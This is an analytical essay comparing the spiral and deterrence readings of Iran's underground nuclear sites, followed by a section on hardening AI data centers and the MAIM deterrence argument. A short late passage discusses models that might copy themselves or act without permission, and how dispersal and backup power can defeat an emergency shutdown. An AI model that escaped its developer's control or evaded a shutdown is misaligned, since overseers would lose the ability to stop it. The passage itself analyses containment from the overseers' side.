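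But the estimate suggested that Iran might extend the halt if it both faced credible pressure and saw other ways to gain security, prestige and regional influence. Besides frightening Iran, the invasion of Iraq removed Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and had once tried to build a nuclear bomb. If Iran had wanted nuclear weapons because it feared Iraq, it had less reason to want them after April 2003.

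Neither halt was complete. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that some weapons-related work had continued after 2003, though not as a coordinated effort, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005 and enriching it in early 2006. Hassan Rouhani, then its chief negotiator, said Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan during its talks with the Europeans, as the deterrence model would predict for an aggressor that receives a concession.

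The evidence from the tunnels is mixed. Iran built the tunnel complex at Isfahan in about 2005, during the suspension, as Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Iran told the IAEA that the tunnels were for storing sensitive materials and equipment in case of attack. At Fordow, by contrast, the construction visible in satellite images stopped in 2004 and resumed in 2006, which roughly matches the suspension. A fearful state might well have relaxed during those two years. Or Iran may not have needed the Fordow tunnels for a while, since it had dug them for the Amad Plan.

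### Fordow under the 2015 agreement

Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in the winter of 2011–12, mainly to almost 20 percent, and by 2013 it had installed about 2,700 centrifuges there. It stopped the 20 percent work in January 2014 under an interim deal. The final agreement, which Iran concluded with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, had detailed terms for the plant:

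- Iran would not enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years.
- It could keep 1,044 centrifuges in one wing, 348 of them to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry and the rest idle.
- It would move the other machines into monitored storage at Natanz.
- Inspectors could visit daily.

Iran carried out these terms, and inspectors found it within the enrichment limits until the middle of 2019. This is the strongest evidence for the spiral model, because sanctions relief persuaded Iran to stop enriching at a plant it had built to be beyond the reach of bombers. Supporters of firmness can reply, probably correctly, that years of sanctions had led Iran to negotiate. But harsher sanctions after 2018 produced no such agreement, so sanctions without an acceptable offer were evidently not enough.

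In 2007 Iran built a second tunnel complex near Natanz, next to the later site at Pickaxe Mountain, and has never explained it. Albright and colleagues found that it seemed dormant for more than a decade and slowly came back into use from about 2020. This only partly fits a state that relaxes under an agreement and digs again when the agreement fails, because the site had already been quiet for years before the 2015 agreement.

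Iran kept building underground missile facilities after the July 2015 nuclear deal. That October, Iranian state television showed missiles in a tunnel that an IRGC commander said was 500 meters underground. In 2017 Iran announced a third underground missile factory. None of this broke the deal, which did not cover missiles. A separate Security Council resolution only called on Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.

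Continued tunneling is evidence against a simple version of the spiral model, in which an agreement makes a frightened state stop digging. But the agreement gave Iran sanctions relief, not safety from attack, and Israel opposed it and was not a party to it. If Iran still expected an Israeli attack, it had good reason to protect the missiles it would use to retaliate, and it now had more money to do so.

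### Withdrawal and restart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on May 8, 2018, and reimposed sanctions. For a year Iran stayed within the agreement's limits and asked the Europeans to make up for the trade it was losing. From May 2019 it exceeded the limits in steps about 60 days apart, announcing each one in advance and promising to reverse it if the sanctions relief returned.

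In its fourth step, in November 2019, Iran fed uranium gas into the centrifuges at Fordow. In January 2021 it resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent there, five weeks after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan. Iran blamed Israel for the killing. In November 2022, days after the IAEA's board rebuked it, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent at the plant.

The order of events supports the spiral model, because every step Iran took followed something it regarded as hostile, but its choice to enrich at Fordow supports the deterrence model. Critics of the agreement had warned that if Iran kept the tunnels there, it could restart enrichment behind 80 meters of rock. They were right about the danger, although Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow only after the United States had stopped honoring the agreement.

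During talks in 2021 and 2022 on reviving the agreement, Iran asked, as a frightened state might, for a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw again. It also asked the United States to take the IRGC off its list of foreign terrorist organizations, a demand that had less to do with the safety of Iran's nuclear sites.

### Sabotage at Natanz and the start of Pickaxe Mountain

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the above-ground hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes it to Israeli sabotage. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear program, responded that Iran would build a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", as Rodgers recounts in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*. Work at Pickaxe Mountain began the same year.

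In April 2021 another act of sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. In June a drone hit a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran moved some of the manufacturing to Isfahan but also repaired the workshop, which was above ground, so it did not bury everything that came under attack.

This episode fits the spiral model better than any other. After someone destroyed a surface building, Iran started its replacement inside a mountain two kilometers away. Iran had left the original hall above ground even though its passive-defense doctrine was by then 17 years old, so it is hard to argue that it would have put the new one underground anyway.

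Sabotage explains why Iran built the replacement inside a mountain, but not why it made the replacement larger than the building it had lost. Albright and colleagues put the planned output at several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, and judged from the estimated size of the halls that they could also hold an enrichment plant.

### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters reported that inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. On June 22, the United States dropped 12 GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances at Isfahan.

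The attack on Fordow shows why depth protects a facility less than it seems to. A GBU-57 bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 meters, while Fordow was at least 80 meters down, according to Rodgers and Comstock's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The bombers therefore aimed at the plant's ventilation shafts. They dropped one bomb to open a hole and the next into the same crater, sending the shock wave down toward the centrifuges. Iranian engineers presumably learned from this, and it is unclear whether any shafts at Pickaxe Mountain have the same weakness.

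Five months after the strikes, Iran had not rebuilt what it had lost. Albright and colleagues saw no repairs to the power supply or the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and soil still blocked the tunnels at Fordow. They judged that Iran could no longer enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant numbers, so by that measure force worked, at least for a time.

Iran did protect what remained. At Natanz it scattered at least 19 cooling units, apparently so that one raid could not destroy them all. At Isfahan it rebuilt the northern tunnel entrance and placed two thick barriers in front of it to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. The Institute for Science and International Security also reported that Iran was reinforcing the entrances of the 2007 tunnels near Natanz with concrete slabs. The institute suspected that Iran had moved uranium or equipment into those tunnels before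 the American strikes.

Taleghan 2, at the Parchin military base, deserves more weight than the other sites because it had been part of Iran's nuclear weapons work. An Israeli strike destroyed it in the fall of 2024, and within a year Iran had almost finished a new building there. Albright and colleagues saw a large cylindrical chamber inside, which could be a vessel for testing the explosives used in a nuclear weapon. Their *Imagery Update* (2026) reported in January that Iran had covered the building with so much concrete that it was unrecognizable. If the chamber is such a vessel, Iran was protecting weapons research while its power supply at Natanz was in ruins. That would be strong evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, but it would not show whether Iran wanted one for safety or for coercion.

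### The digging before the 2026 war

Protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025, and an American or Israeli attack began to look likely. Iran was burying its nuclear sites further before any attack came. In *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (2026), Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reported in late January that Iran was again covering two of the three tunnel entrances at Isfahan with soil. The Jerusalem Post reported that by February 10 Iran was also hurrying to protect Pickaxe Mountain.

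Filling a facility's entrances with soil makes it harder for bombs and commandos to get in, but also harder to get anything out. A government about to rush for a bomb would want quick access to its uranium, so this looks like preparation to withstand an attack. The northern entrance stayed open, though, which weakens the inference.

The United States was negotiating with Iran at the time, and David Albright, the institute's founder, drew the lesson that a supporter of the deterrence model would. "Stalling the negotiations has its benefits," he wrote, because Iran had spent the previous weeks burying Taleghan 2 (Deccan Chronicle's *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*). On this view, talks are a concession that gives a rival time to dig. But Iran used the time to protect itself against an attack that did come, on February 28.

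Trump cited Iran's digging when he explained his reasons for the war. In remarks carried by WHMI, a Michigan radio station, he said Iran had started work at a different site, "protected by granite", where it wanted to go much deeper. An analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) identified the site as Pickaxe Mountain. Iran had begun work there after the sabotage of 2020, so the digging followed one attack and later became one of Trump's reasons for war. Even so, American and Israeli forces did not strike the tunnels and hit only a vehicle nearby.

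### The memorandum and the alleged breach

The United States and Iran ended the fighting with a memorandum of understanding on June 17, 2026, in which Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Three weeks later, FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) accused Iran of breaking this promise. Satellite images from late June showed vehicles on the roads to the western tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, and the Institute for Science and International Security took this as a sign that Iran was still building inside and hardening an entrance. CSIS later confirmed that construction had continued rapidly.

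The work almost certainly continued, but it is less certain that this breached the promise. FDD argued that any reasonable reading of the promise rules out construction at nuclear facilities. Iran's foreign ministry said that no nuclear activity was taking place at the mountain, which would put the site outside the promise. That argument is weak, because Iran had announced a centrifuge plant there in 2020. Iran would have a better case if the crews were only reinforcing entrances, because that would not increase its capacity to enrich uranium. The institute saw no significant activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan after the memorandum.

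FDD sensibly proposed testing Iran by demanding immediate access for inspectors and treating a refusal as a sign of bad faith. It also wanted the United States to prepare military options in case Iran refused or kept building. The truce did not last long enough for either, and fighting resumed on July 7, mostly over the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil.

The three weeks of truce are a poor test of conciliation, because a construction project with crews and contracts takes time to stop, and Iranian leaders who had seen two wars in a year had little reason to trust a short memorandum. Still, Iran did not pause work at the site its enemies were watching most closely, as a government eager to show good faith could have done.

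### Six years of images of Pickaxe Mountain

The CSIS study of September 2026 is the most thorough public account of work at the mountain. Rodgers and Comstock relied mainly on radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse and looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright, so changes in brightness show where people have been at work. Optical images of the same places showed how much bare soil the crews had exposed. Together they reveal three periods:

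- From 2020 to April 2024, heavy construction, with a great deal of freshly exposed soil.
- From April 2024 to January 2026, much less change, apart from a burst of work in late 2025.
- From January 2026, heavy use of every road at once, more than at any time in the site's history.

In the most recent period, the radar signal rose while bare soil decreased. Crews were paving roads, raising and hardening the entrances, and carting away excavated rock. The study infers that Iran has mostly finished digging and is now fitting out the inside.

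These dates fit the spiral model less well than news reports suggest. The quietest period includes both the Israeli strikes of October 2024 and the war of June 2025. Work picked up after that war, and by the end of September Iran had completed a security barrier around the whole site, but Albright and colleagues date its start to early 2025, before the war. The largest surge in work came in January 2026, when no one had bombed Iran for six months but many people expected an attack. Iran may have been responding to that threat, or the project may simply have reached that stage.

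CSIS gives three likely purposes for the site:

- It could be the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran announced in 2020.
- It could also hold an enrichment plant able to raise Iran's 60 percent uranium to weapon grade.
- It could take over weapons-related work such as metallurgy, which Iran lost when the buildings at Isfahan were destroyed.

Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into the mountain in the fall of 2025. When reporters asked Trump about this on July 21, he said, "They may have, we don't have it on record." CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim, but it found reasons to doubt that Iran was enriching there yet. Construction was continuous, security inside the site had not increased, and the only visible vehicles were for building work.

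The number of machines is uncertain too. Croucher wrote of thousands, while FDD wrote that perhaps a few hundred advanced ones survived. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's centrifuge production since 2021, so nobody outside Iran has a reliable count. Even if the claim is true, it would show only that Iran has stored centrifuges, not that it has built an enrichment plant. Iran would have the same reason to move its last machines underground whether it meant to use them soon or only to keep them.

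Pickaxe Mountain is a harder target than Fordow. In *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment says that it is probably at least 100 meters deep and that an attacker could at best collapse the entrances. Depth estimates are rough because some rely on the volume of excavated rock, and a tunnel that slopes downward produces as much rock as a level one. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told DW that Iran might eventually concentrate enrichment and even weapons-related work in one such heavily protected site.

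### Threats that did not stop the work

Trump has threatened Pickaxe Mountain by name at least four times. On July 13 he said, "We're going to take out Pickaxe Mountain. Tell the Iranians to be ready." On July 21 he said American forces would hit the area "probably pretty soon". On November 2, the day before the midterm elections, he told Fox News that attacking it would not be "a big deal" and would take an hour (Cook, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*, 2026). On November 26 he said the United States would "absolutely" hit the site if it struck Iran again, but had not seen "any real activity there" (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

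That last remark is hard to reconcile with the satellite images, unless he meant nuclear activity rather than construction. Threats like these are close to the worst case for a firm policy, because Iran learns exactly which site to reinforce, and each threat that isn't carried out makes the next one less believable.

American policy changed direction several times that autumn. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. In early November the United States struck Iran again while Trump claimed progress in negotiations, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime at home.

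Rezaei called Vance's letter a sign of the "Iranian nation's strength and victory". The deterrence model predicts that a rival will take a friendly gesture this way, but Rezaei was speaking in public during a war and could hardly have called the letter anything else. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described the letter as positive but saw no need to meet the Americans yet.

On December 1 Trump said that Washington was no longer seeking an agreement, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement as Middle East tensions* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that by December 5 he was telling Fox News that any deal would have to last, and that otherwise the United States would strike again. An Iranian official could not have been sure from these statements whether stopping construction would make the country safer.

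### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran has not let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. The agency has not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. It has seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it thinks much of the uranium is.

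Iran's exclusion of inspectors is the strongest recent evidence for the deterrence reading. Iran is refusing to let them count uranium close to weapon grade, which goes well beyond keeping a tunnel's layout secret. President Masoud Pezeshkian made the refusal look worse in September 2025, when he said that satellite images could not settle what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should go and see. According to CSIS, Iran has reportedly never answered the inspectors' requests to visit the site.

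Iran's explanation follows the spiral model. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a point about the order of events, since inspectors were visiting Natanz and Fordow until Israel attacked. An inventory would also show an attacker where the uranium is. In July, Trump said of Iran's program, "We follow the material, that's where the action is."

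Secrecy also protects Iran after an attack. Croucher argues that doubt is the main protection at Pickaxe Mountain because it makes a strike's success harder to verify, leaves open the possibility that something survived, and turns every strike into a political fight in Washington. That protection would be equally useful to a fearful government and to one secretly preparing a weapon. The longer Iran refuses even a limited count, the less well fear alone explains the refusal, although the continuing threats mean that explanation is still not unreasonable.

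### The new tunnels near Behjatabad

Iran is building an underground facility at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, faster than it usually builds such sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute thinks the site could have several military uses, including missiles, and does not rule out a nuclear one (The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*).

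Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, expects the probable missile base to have five tunnel entrances. Crews first dug into the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months, and Lair suspects that the geology there was unsuitable. The rock they left is reddish, unlike the gray and gold rock from the current tunnels. He estimates from the mountain's height that the tunnels could be 150 meters deep, or 200 if they turn toward the center. That would make the base deeper than the enrichment plant at Fordow.

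Lair's guess will be fairly easy to check. Iranian missile bases usually have garages and missile-testing buildings above ground, and he would reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. If he is right, Iran's deepest new tunnels, which crews kept digging through the war of 2026, are for weapons it has fired in two wars rather than for its nuclear program.

### Why timing alone cannot show motive

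Iran has often dug more after an attack or when it expected one, but an aggressive government that lost a surface plant would also put the next one under a mountain.

More digging after an attack is weak evidence that Iran is fearful rather than aggressive, because either kind of state would probably dig more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, and that a fearful state would dig more after an attack 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 80 percent. Extra digging would then raise the chance that Iran is fearful only from 50 to 53 percent. A pause in digging after a believable assurance would be much better evidence. If a fearful state would pause 60 percent of the time and an aggressive one 20 percent, a pause would raise the chance from 50 to 75 percent. But Iran has been attacked many times and has had only one long period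 of assurance, so there have been few chances to observe such a pause.

Digging also provokes attacks, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Israel struck in June 2025, the day after Iran declared a new enrichment plant, and Trump cited work at Pickaxe Mountain to justify the war of 2026. Large tunnels take years to plan and build, so work that appears after a strike might have happened anyway. Analysts also look harder at Iran after a war, so they are more likely to find new sites.

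Pickaxe Mountain avoids some of these problems, so it is better evidence that attacks drive Iran underground than any general rise in digging. Salehi publicly presented it as the replacement for a specific building that had just exploded, and Iran had been willing to keep that building above ground.

### The verdict on Iran

The spiral model better explains why Iran's sites have become so deep and so closed. No attack since 2020 has led Iran to bury less, and the most worrying site today began as a response to sabotage. The deterrence model better explains what Iran was willing to do for a weapons option. Iran ran a secret bomb program until 2003, stopped it when the likely consequences grew worse, kept digging missile tunnels while under an agreement, and now refuses to let anyone count its uranium.

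Iran therefore looks most like Glaser's mixed case, a state that is insecure and also has aims beyond its own safety. Its insecurity is better established, since Israel and the United States have repeatedly attacked it. The extent of its other aims is harder to judge, and its support for armed allies abroad is better evidence of them than its buried facilities are.

For policy, the difference between pressure and attack matters more than the spiral or deterrence label. Iran made its two largest retreats, in 2003 and 2015, under heavy pressure, before Israel or the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and when other governments offered terms it could accept. The 2025 strikes damaged its enrichment plants more than either retreat did, but they led to inspectors losing access and left the uranium unaccounted for. Rodgers and Comstock conclude that bombing Iran every few months is unsustainable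 and that only a verifiable agreement is likely to last. The record supports that conclusion, but Iran would have to accept inspectors inside Pickaxe Mountain, and nobody has yet found terms on which it will.

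## What hardening an AI site involves and who has reason to do it

Iran spent two decades protecting its facilities from air attack, and its own attacks have since given its neighbors reason to do the same. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Drones hit two directly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Six months later, AWS was telling customers to leave its sites in the region and had given no date for the sites' recovery, according to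 Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because of its possible role in American military and intelligence work. The US military does run some of its computing on AWS, though it is unclear whether the strikes affected any of it. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans but failed.

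The damaged sites provided general cloud services. But in April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI site under construction near an air base in Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops. They released a video with a map that purported to show the site's location.

### Forms of hardening

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Six people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the UAE is now revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The changes under discussion include most of the ways to harden an AI site.

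**Burial.** Officials are considering putting some of the data centers underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Heat makes this harder than burying centrifuges. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system must carry to the open air or a body of water. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip) fits in only about 2,000 square meters. But it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat around the clock. A mountain can shelter the halls, but the power lines and at least part of the cooling system will probably stay exposed. Fordow's ventilation shafts were a similar weakness on a smaller scale.

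The Emirati redesign includes jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Most data centers have only fences, cameras and guarded entrances, which keep out people on the ground.

**Dispersal.** The UAE will probably build a network of sites across the country instead of one campus of 10 square miles. AWS had already divided its Emirati region into three zones so that a failure in one would leave the others running, but the drones knocked out two of them on the same day. Many separate sites can run finished models for users, but training a large model usually requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the cables linking racks of chips to the first layer of switches reach only about 50 meters. Training methods that need less communication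 between chips would ease this limit.

**Spare power and cooling.** Data centers depend on outdoor cooling units and generators, so an attack can shut down a site without damaging its chips. The UAE is considering backup systems for both, along with blast-resistant concrete.

**Security against theft and insiders.** Concrete does not stop someone from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and running the model elsewhere. To prevent this, an operator can screen its staff, limit who has access to the weights and cut the training computers off from the internet. It cannot keep everyone out of the site, because large training runs need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

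### What a rival can see

| Form of hardening | Visible from outside | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | Excavated rock, tunnel entrances, roads, power lines, cooling equipment | The number and type of chips, and what they are doing |
| Air defense | Launchers and radars | How well they would work |
| Dispersal | Each large site | Many small sites, and whether the sites work together |
| Spare power and cooling | Generators and cooling units | Whether the owner fears an attack or an ordinary power cut |
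| Security against theft and insiders | Fences and gates | Nearly everything else |

Cooling equipment reveals most large sites. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that big chillers are hard to hide and uses them to estimate a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images of one building showed the blur of moving fans and, later, water vapor above the cooling towers, so analysts concluded that it was operating. For another building, they also relied on cars parked out front.

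In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellite images alone are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They add that governments already have sensors that can detect underground construction, which would make it harder to bury a site in secret.

Small sites are much easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though they consider the upper end difficult. By their rough count, the owners of about a million advanced AI chips are still unknown. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could hide a training cluster on the seabed and found that an underground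 site, or one disguised as another kind of industry, was more likely.

A rival will therefore notice protection against bombs long before it notices protection against spies. The biggest change at a site might be that half the staff have lost access to the model weights, and satellite images cannot show this.

### MAIM and its case against burial

The UAE is worried about a neighbor at war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the most powerful states should expect threats to their AI projects in peacetime too. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

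Hendrycks and colleagues start from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such an AI might be able to dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore act before either happened. They could spy on the project, interfere with it covertly or attack its computers. As a further step they could strike the data center itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. If every government expects such a response, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

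MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missile defenses as a precedent. They want similar understandings against fortifying data centers and warn that even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival. They treat burial as something a state would do to shield a bid for monopoly, and give several reasons why it would not work:

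- Building underground can take three to five times as long as building a standard data center.
- Total spending would reach several hundreds of billions of dollars, and the digging would use up money meant for chips.
- Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is far more complex than cooling a small installation.
- Expanding the finished site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.
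- Rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction period.
- Hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage, and rivals could threaten other things the state values.

The last reason holds regardless of what burial costs. Burying a data center would protect it against physical attack, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the least necessary way to stop a project. The other reasons depend on engineering, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no source or calculation for their time and cost figures.

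### Whether the figures hold up

The claim about time is plausible. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, so three to five times as long would be six to ten years. Iran began work at Pickaxe Mountain in 2020 and still seemed to be fitting out the inside six years later, though sanctions and war may have slowed it down. According to Teague and colleagues, a new generation of AI chips appears every 12 to 18 months, so the tunnels' designers would have to guess the power and cooling needs of chips at least four generations ahead.

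Expansion is probably a bigger obstacle. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Horinger grew from about 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents as Huawei opened new buildings beside the first. A buried site could grow that fast only if the builder had already dug the extra halls. In *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, Fadilpasic (2026) makes a similar point about commercial sites, where each expansion would mean more drilling or blasting. He also cites the costs of waterproofing, ventilation, humidity control and a shell strong enough to hold up the soil.

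The cost figure is harder to defend. Ngo (2025), in *Singapore ranked world’s 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*, reports ordinary construction costs from $6.12 per watt in Shanghai to $14.53 in Singapore, so a 1-gigawatt building would cost roughly $6 billion to $15 billion. Chips cost much more. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is priced at $30 billion. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) estimates $25 billion to $30 billion for a fully equipped 500-megawatt site with its own power supply, or $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

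If burial multiplied construction costs by five, even at Singapore's prices, it would add about $58 billion per gigawatt, bringing the total to around $90 billion to $120 billion. A buried 1-gigawatt site would still cost less than the several hundred billion dollars given by Hendrycks and colleagues, while a 5-gigawatt site could cost $150 billion to $300 billion without burial. Their figure therefore depends more on the site's size than on its depth. A government that thought its survival depended on AI might well pay the added cost of burial.

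Amberg Engineering, which designs caverns, compared the costs of building a client's data center above and below ground and found them similar, according to Smith (2023), in *Data centres*. Amberg has an interest in that result, and the article does not give the size of the project. But Amberg's expert, Antonia Cornaro, said that the cooling system "requires a complete rethink", which agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues.

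Reusing an old mine or bunker avoids much of the digging and could make burial faster and cheaper. But Fadilpasic notes that few mines have both a nearby power source and the necessary connections.

### What has been built

The largest known AI sites stand above ground, where satellites can track their construction. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger data center had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and that the equipment and buildings together were worth $6.4 billion. It expected the site to reach 351 megawatts in early 2028. Its article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would give Colossus 2 more than a million H100-equivalents.

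Underground data centers exist, but those with published figures are tiny compared with AI sites. A 2-megawatt data center has run since 2010 in an old bomb shelter beneath a cathedral in Helsinki. It uses seawater for cooling and heats 500 homes. Others occupy limestone mines in the United States and a former NATO ammunition store in Norway. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025) describes another, Intacture, under construction inside a working mine in the Italian Dolomites.

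An American firm is offering a design for an underground data center of up to 1,000 megawatts that would need neither the electricity grid nor a public water supply (Salivio, *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, 2026). It hopes to sign its first deals in 2027, so the design is still untested. Two other companies, Traysar and Armada, are developing AI computing units that the US military could bury quickly with a truck-mounted drilling rig (ServerNews, *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*, 2026). Armada specializes in small computing units placed near their users, which are very different from a site for training the largest models.

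The UAE comes closest to burying AI sites on a large scale, but it may decide not to. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody is yet burying a training site on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

### Reasons unrelated to a bid for dominance

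A country can have good reason to harden its AI sites simply because it is near a war. The UAE depends on American chips and agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them, so it is in a poor position to seek a monopoly of its own. But it needs investors to believe that their equipment will survive. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, told Reuters that all the Gulf's governments would be looking for ways to reduce the danger from attacks on such sites. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects these attacks to spread beyond the Middle East, according to Kahn. Still, American companies are partners in the Emirati project, and a Chinese planner might see its buried halls as a protected reserve of American computing power.

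The depth of a site gives some clue about which attacker its owner fears. Blast-resistant concrete and drone interceptors make sense against the kind of attack that damaged the AWS sites. They would be poor protection against a major power with hypersonic missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against.

Terrorism was a reason to build data centers underground long before governments competed over AI. In 2012 the engineering firm Arup told Hong Kong's government that putting data centers in rock caverns would reduce the risk from accidents, explosions and terrorist attacks, as The Register (2013) reported. Hong Kong's main reason for considering caverns was a shortage of land. Other builders want to save on cooling or protect equipment from storms. Salivio's article lists easier permits and less noise as selling points of the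 new American design, so a company that buries a data center in Virginia may mainly want to avoid objections from neighbors.

Nearly every developer of advanced models has reason to harden its sites against theft. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* predicts that sites worth tens of billions of dollars will be among the most attractive targets for criminals and hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves urge governments to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But staff screening and isolated networks also keep out a rival government's agents, so a state that followed this advice would make its projects harder to sabotage.

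A developer may also need to protect the outside world from the model. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. If a model might try to copy itself or act without permission, its developer has reason to restrict its network connections and closely watch who works with it. To outsiders, these measures could look like preparation against spies or sabotage.

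Some measures that protect a site against attack make it harder to contain a model. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all the chips are in one facility, the operator can cut their power from a single point. Dispersal and backup power make a site harder for an enemy to shut down, but can also hinder the owner from shutting it down in an emergency. A developer that mainly fears its own model would want strict limits on access and a reliable off switch, and would have little reason to build inside a mountain.

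## Which reading fits a rival that hardens its AI sites

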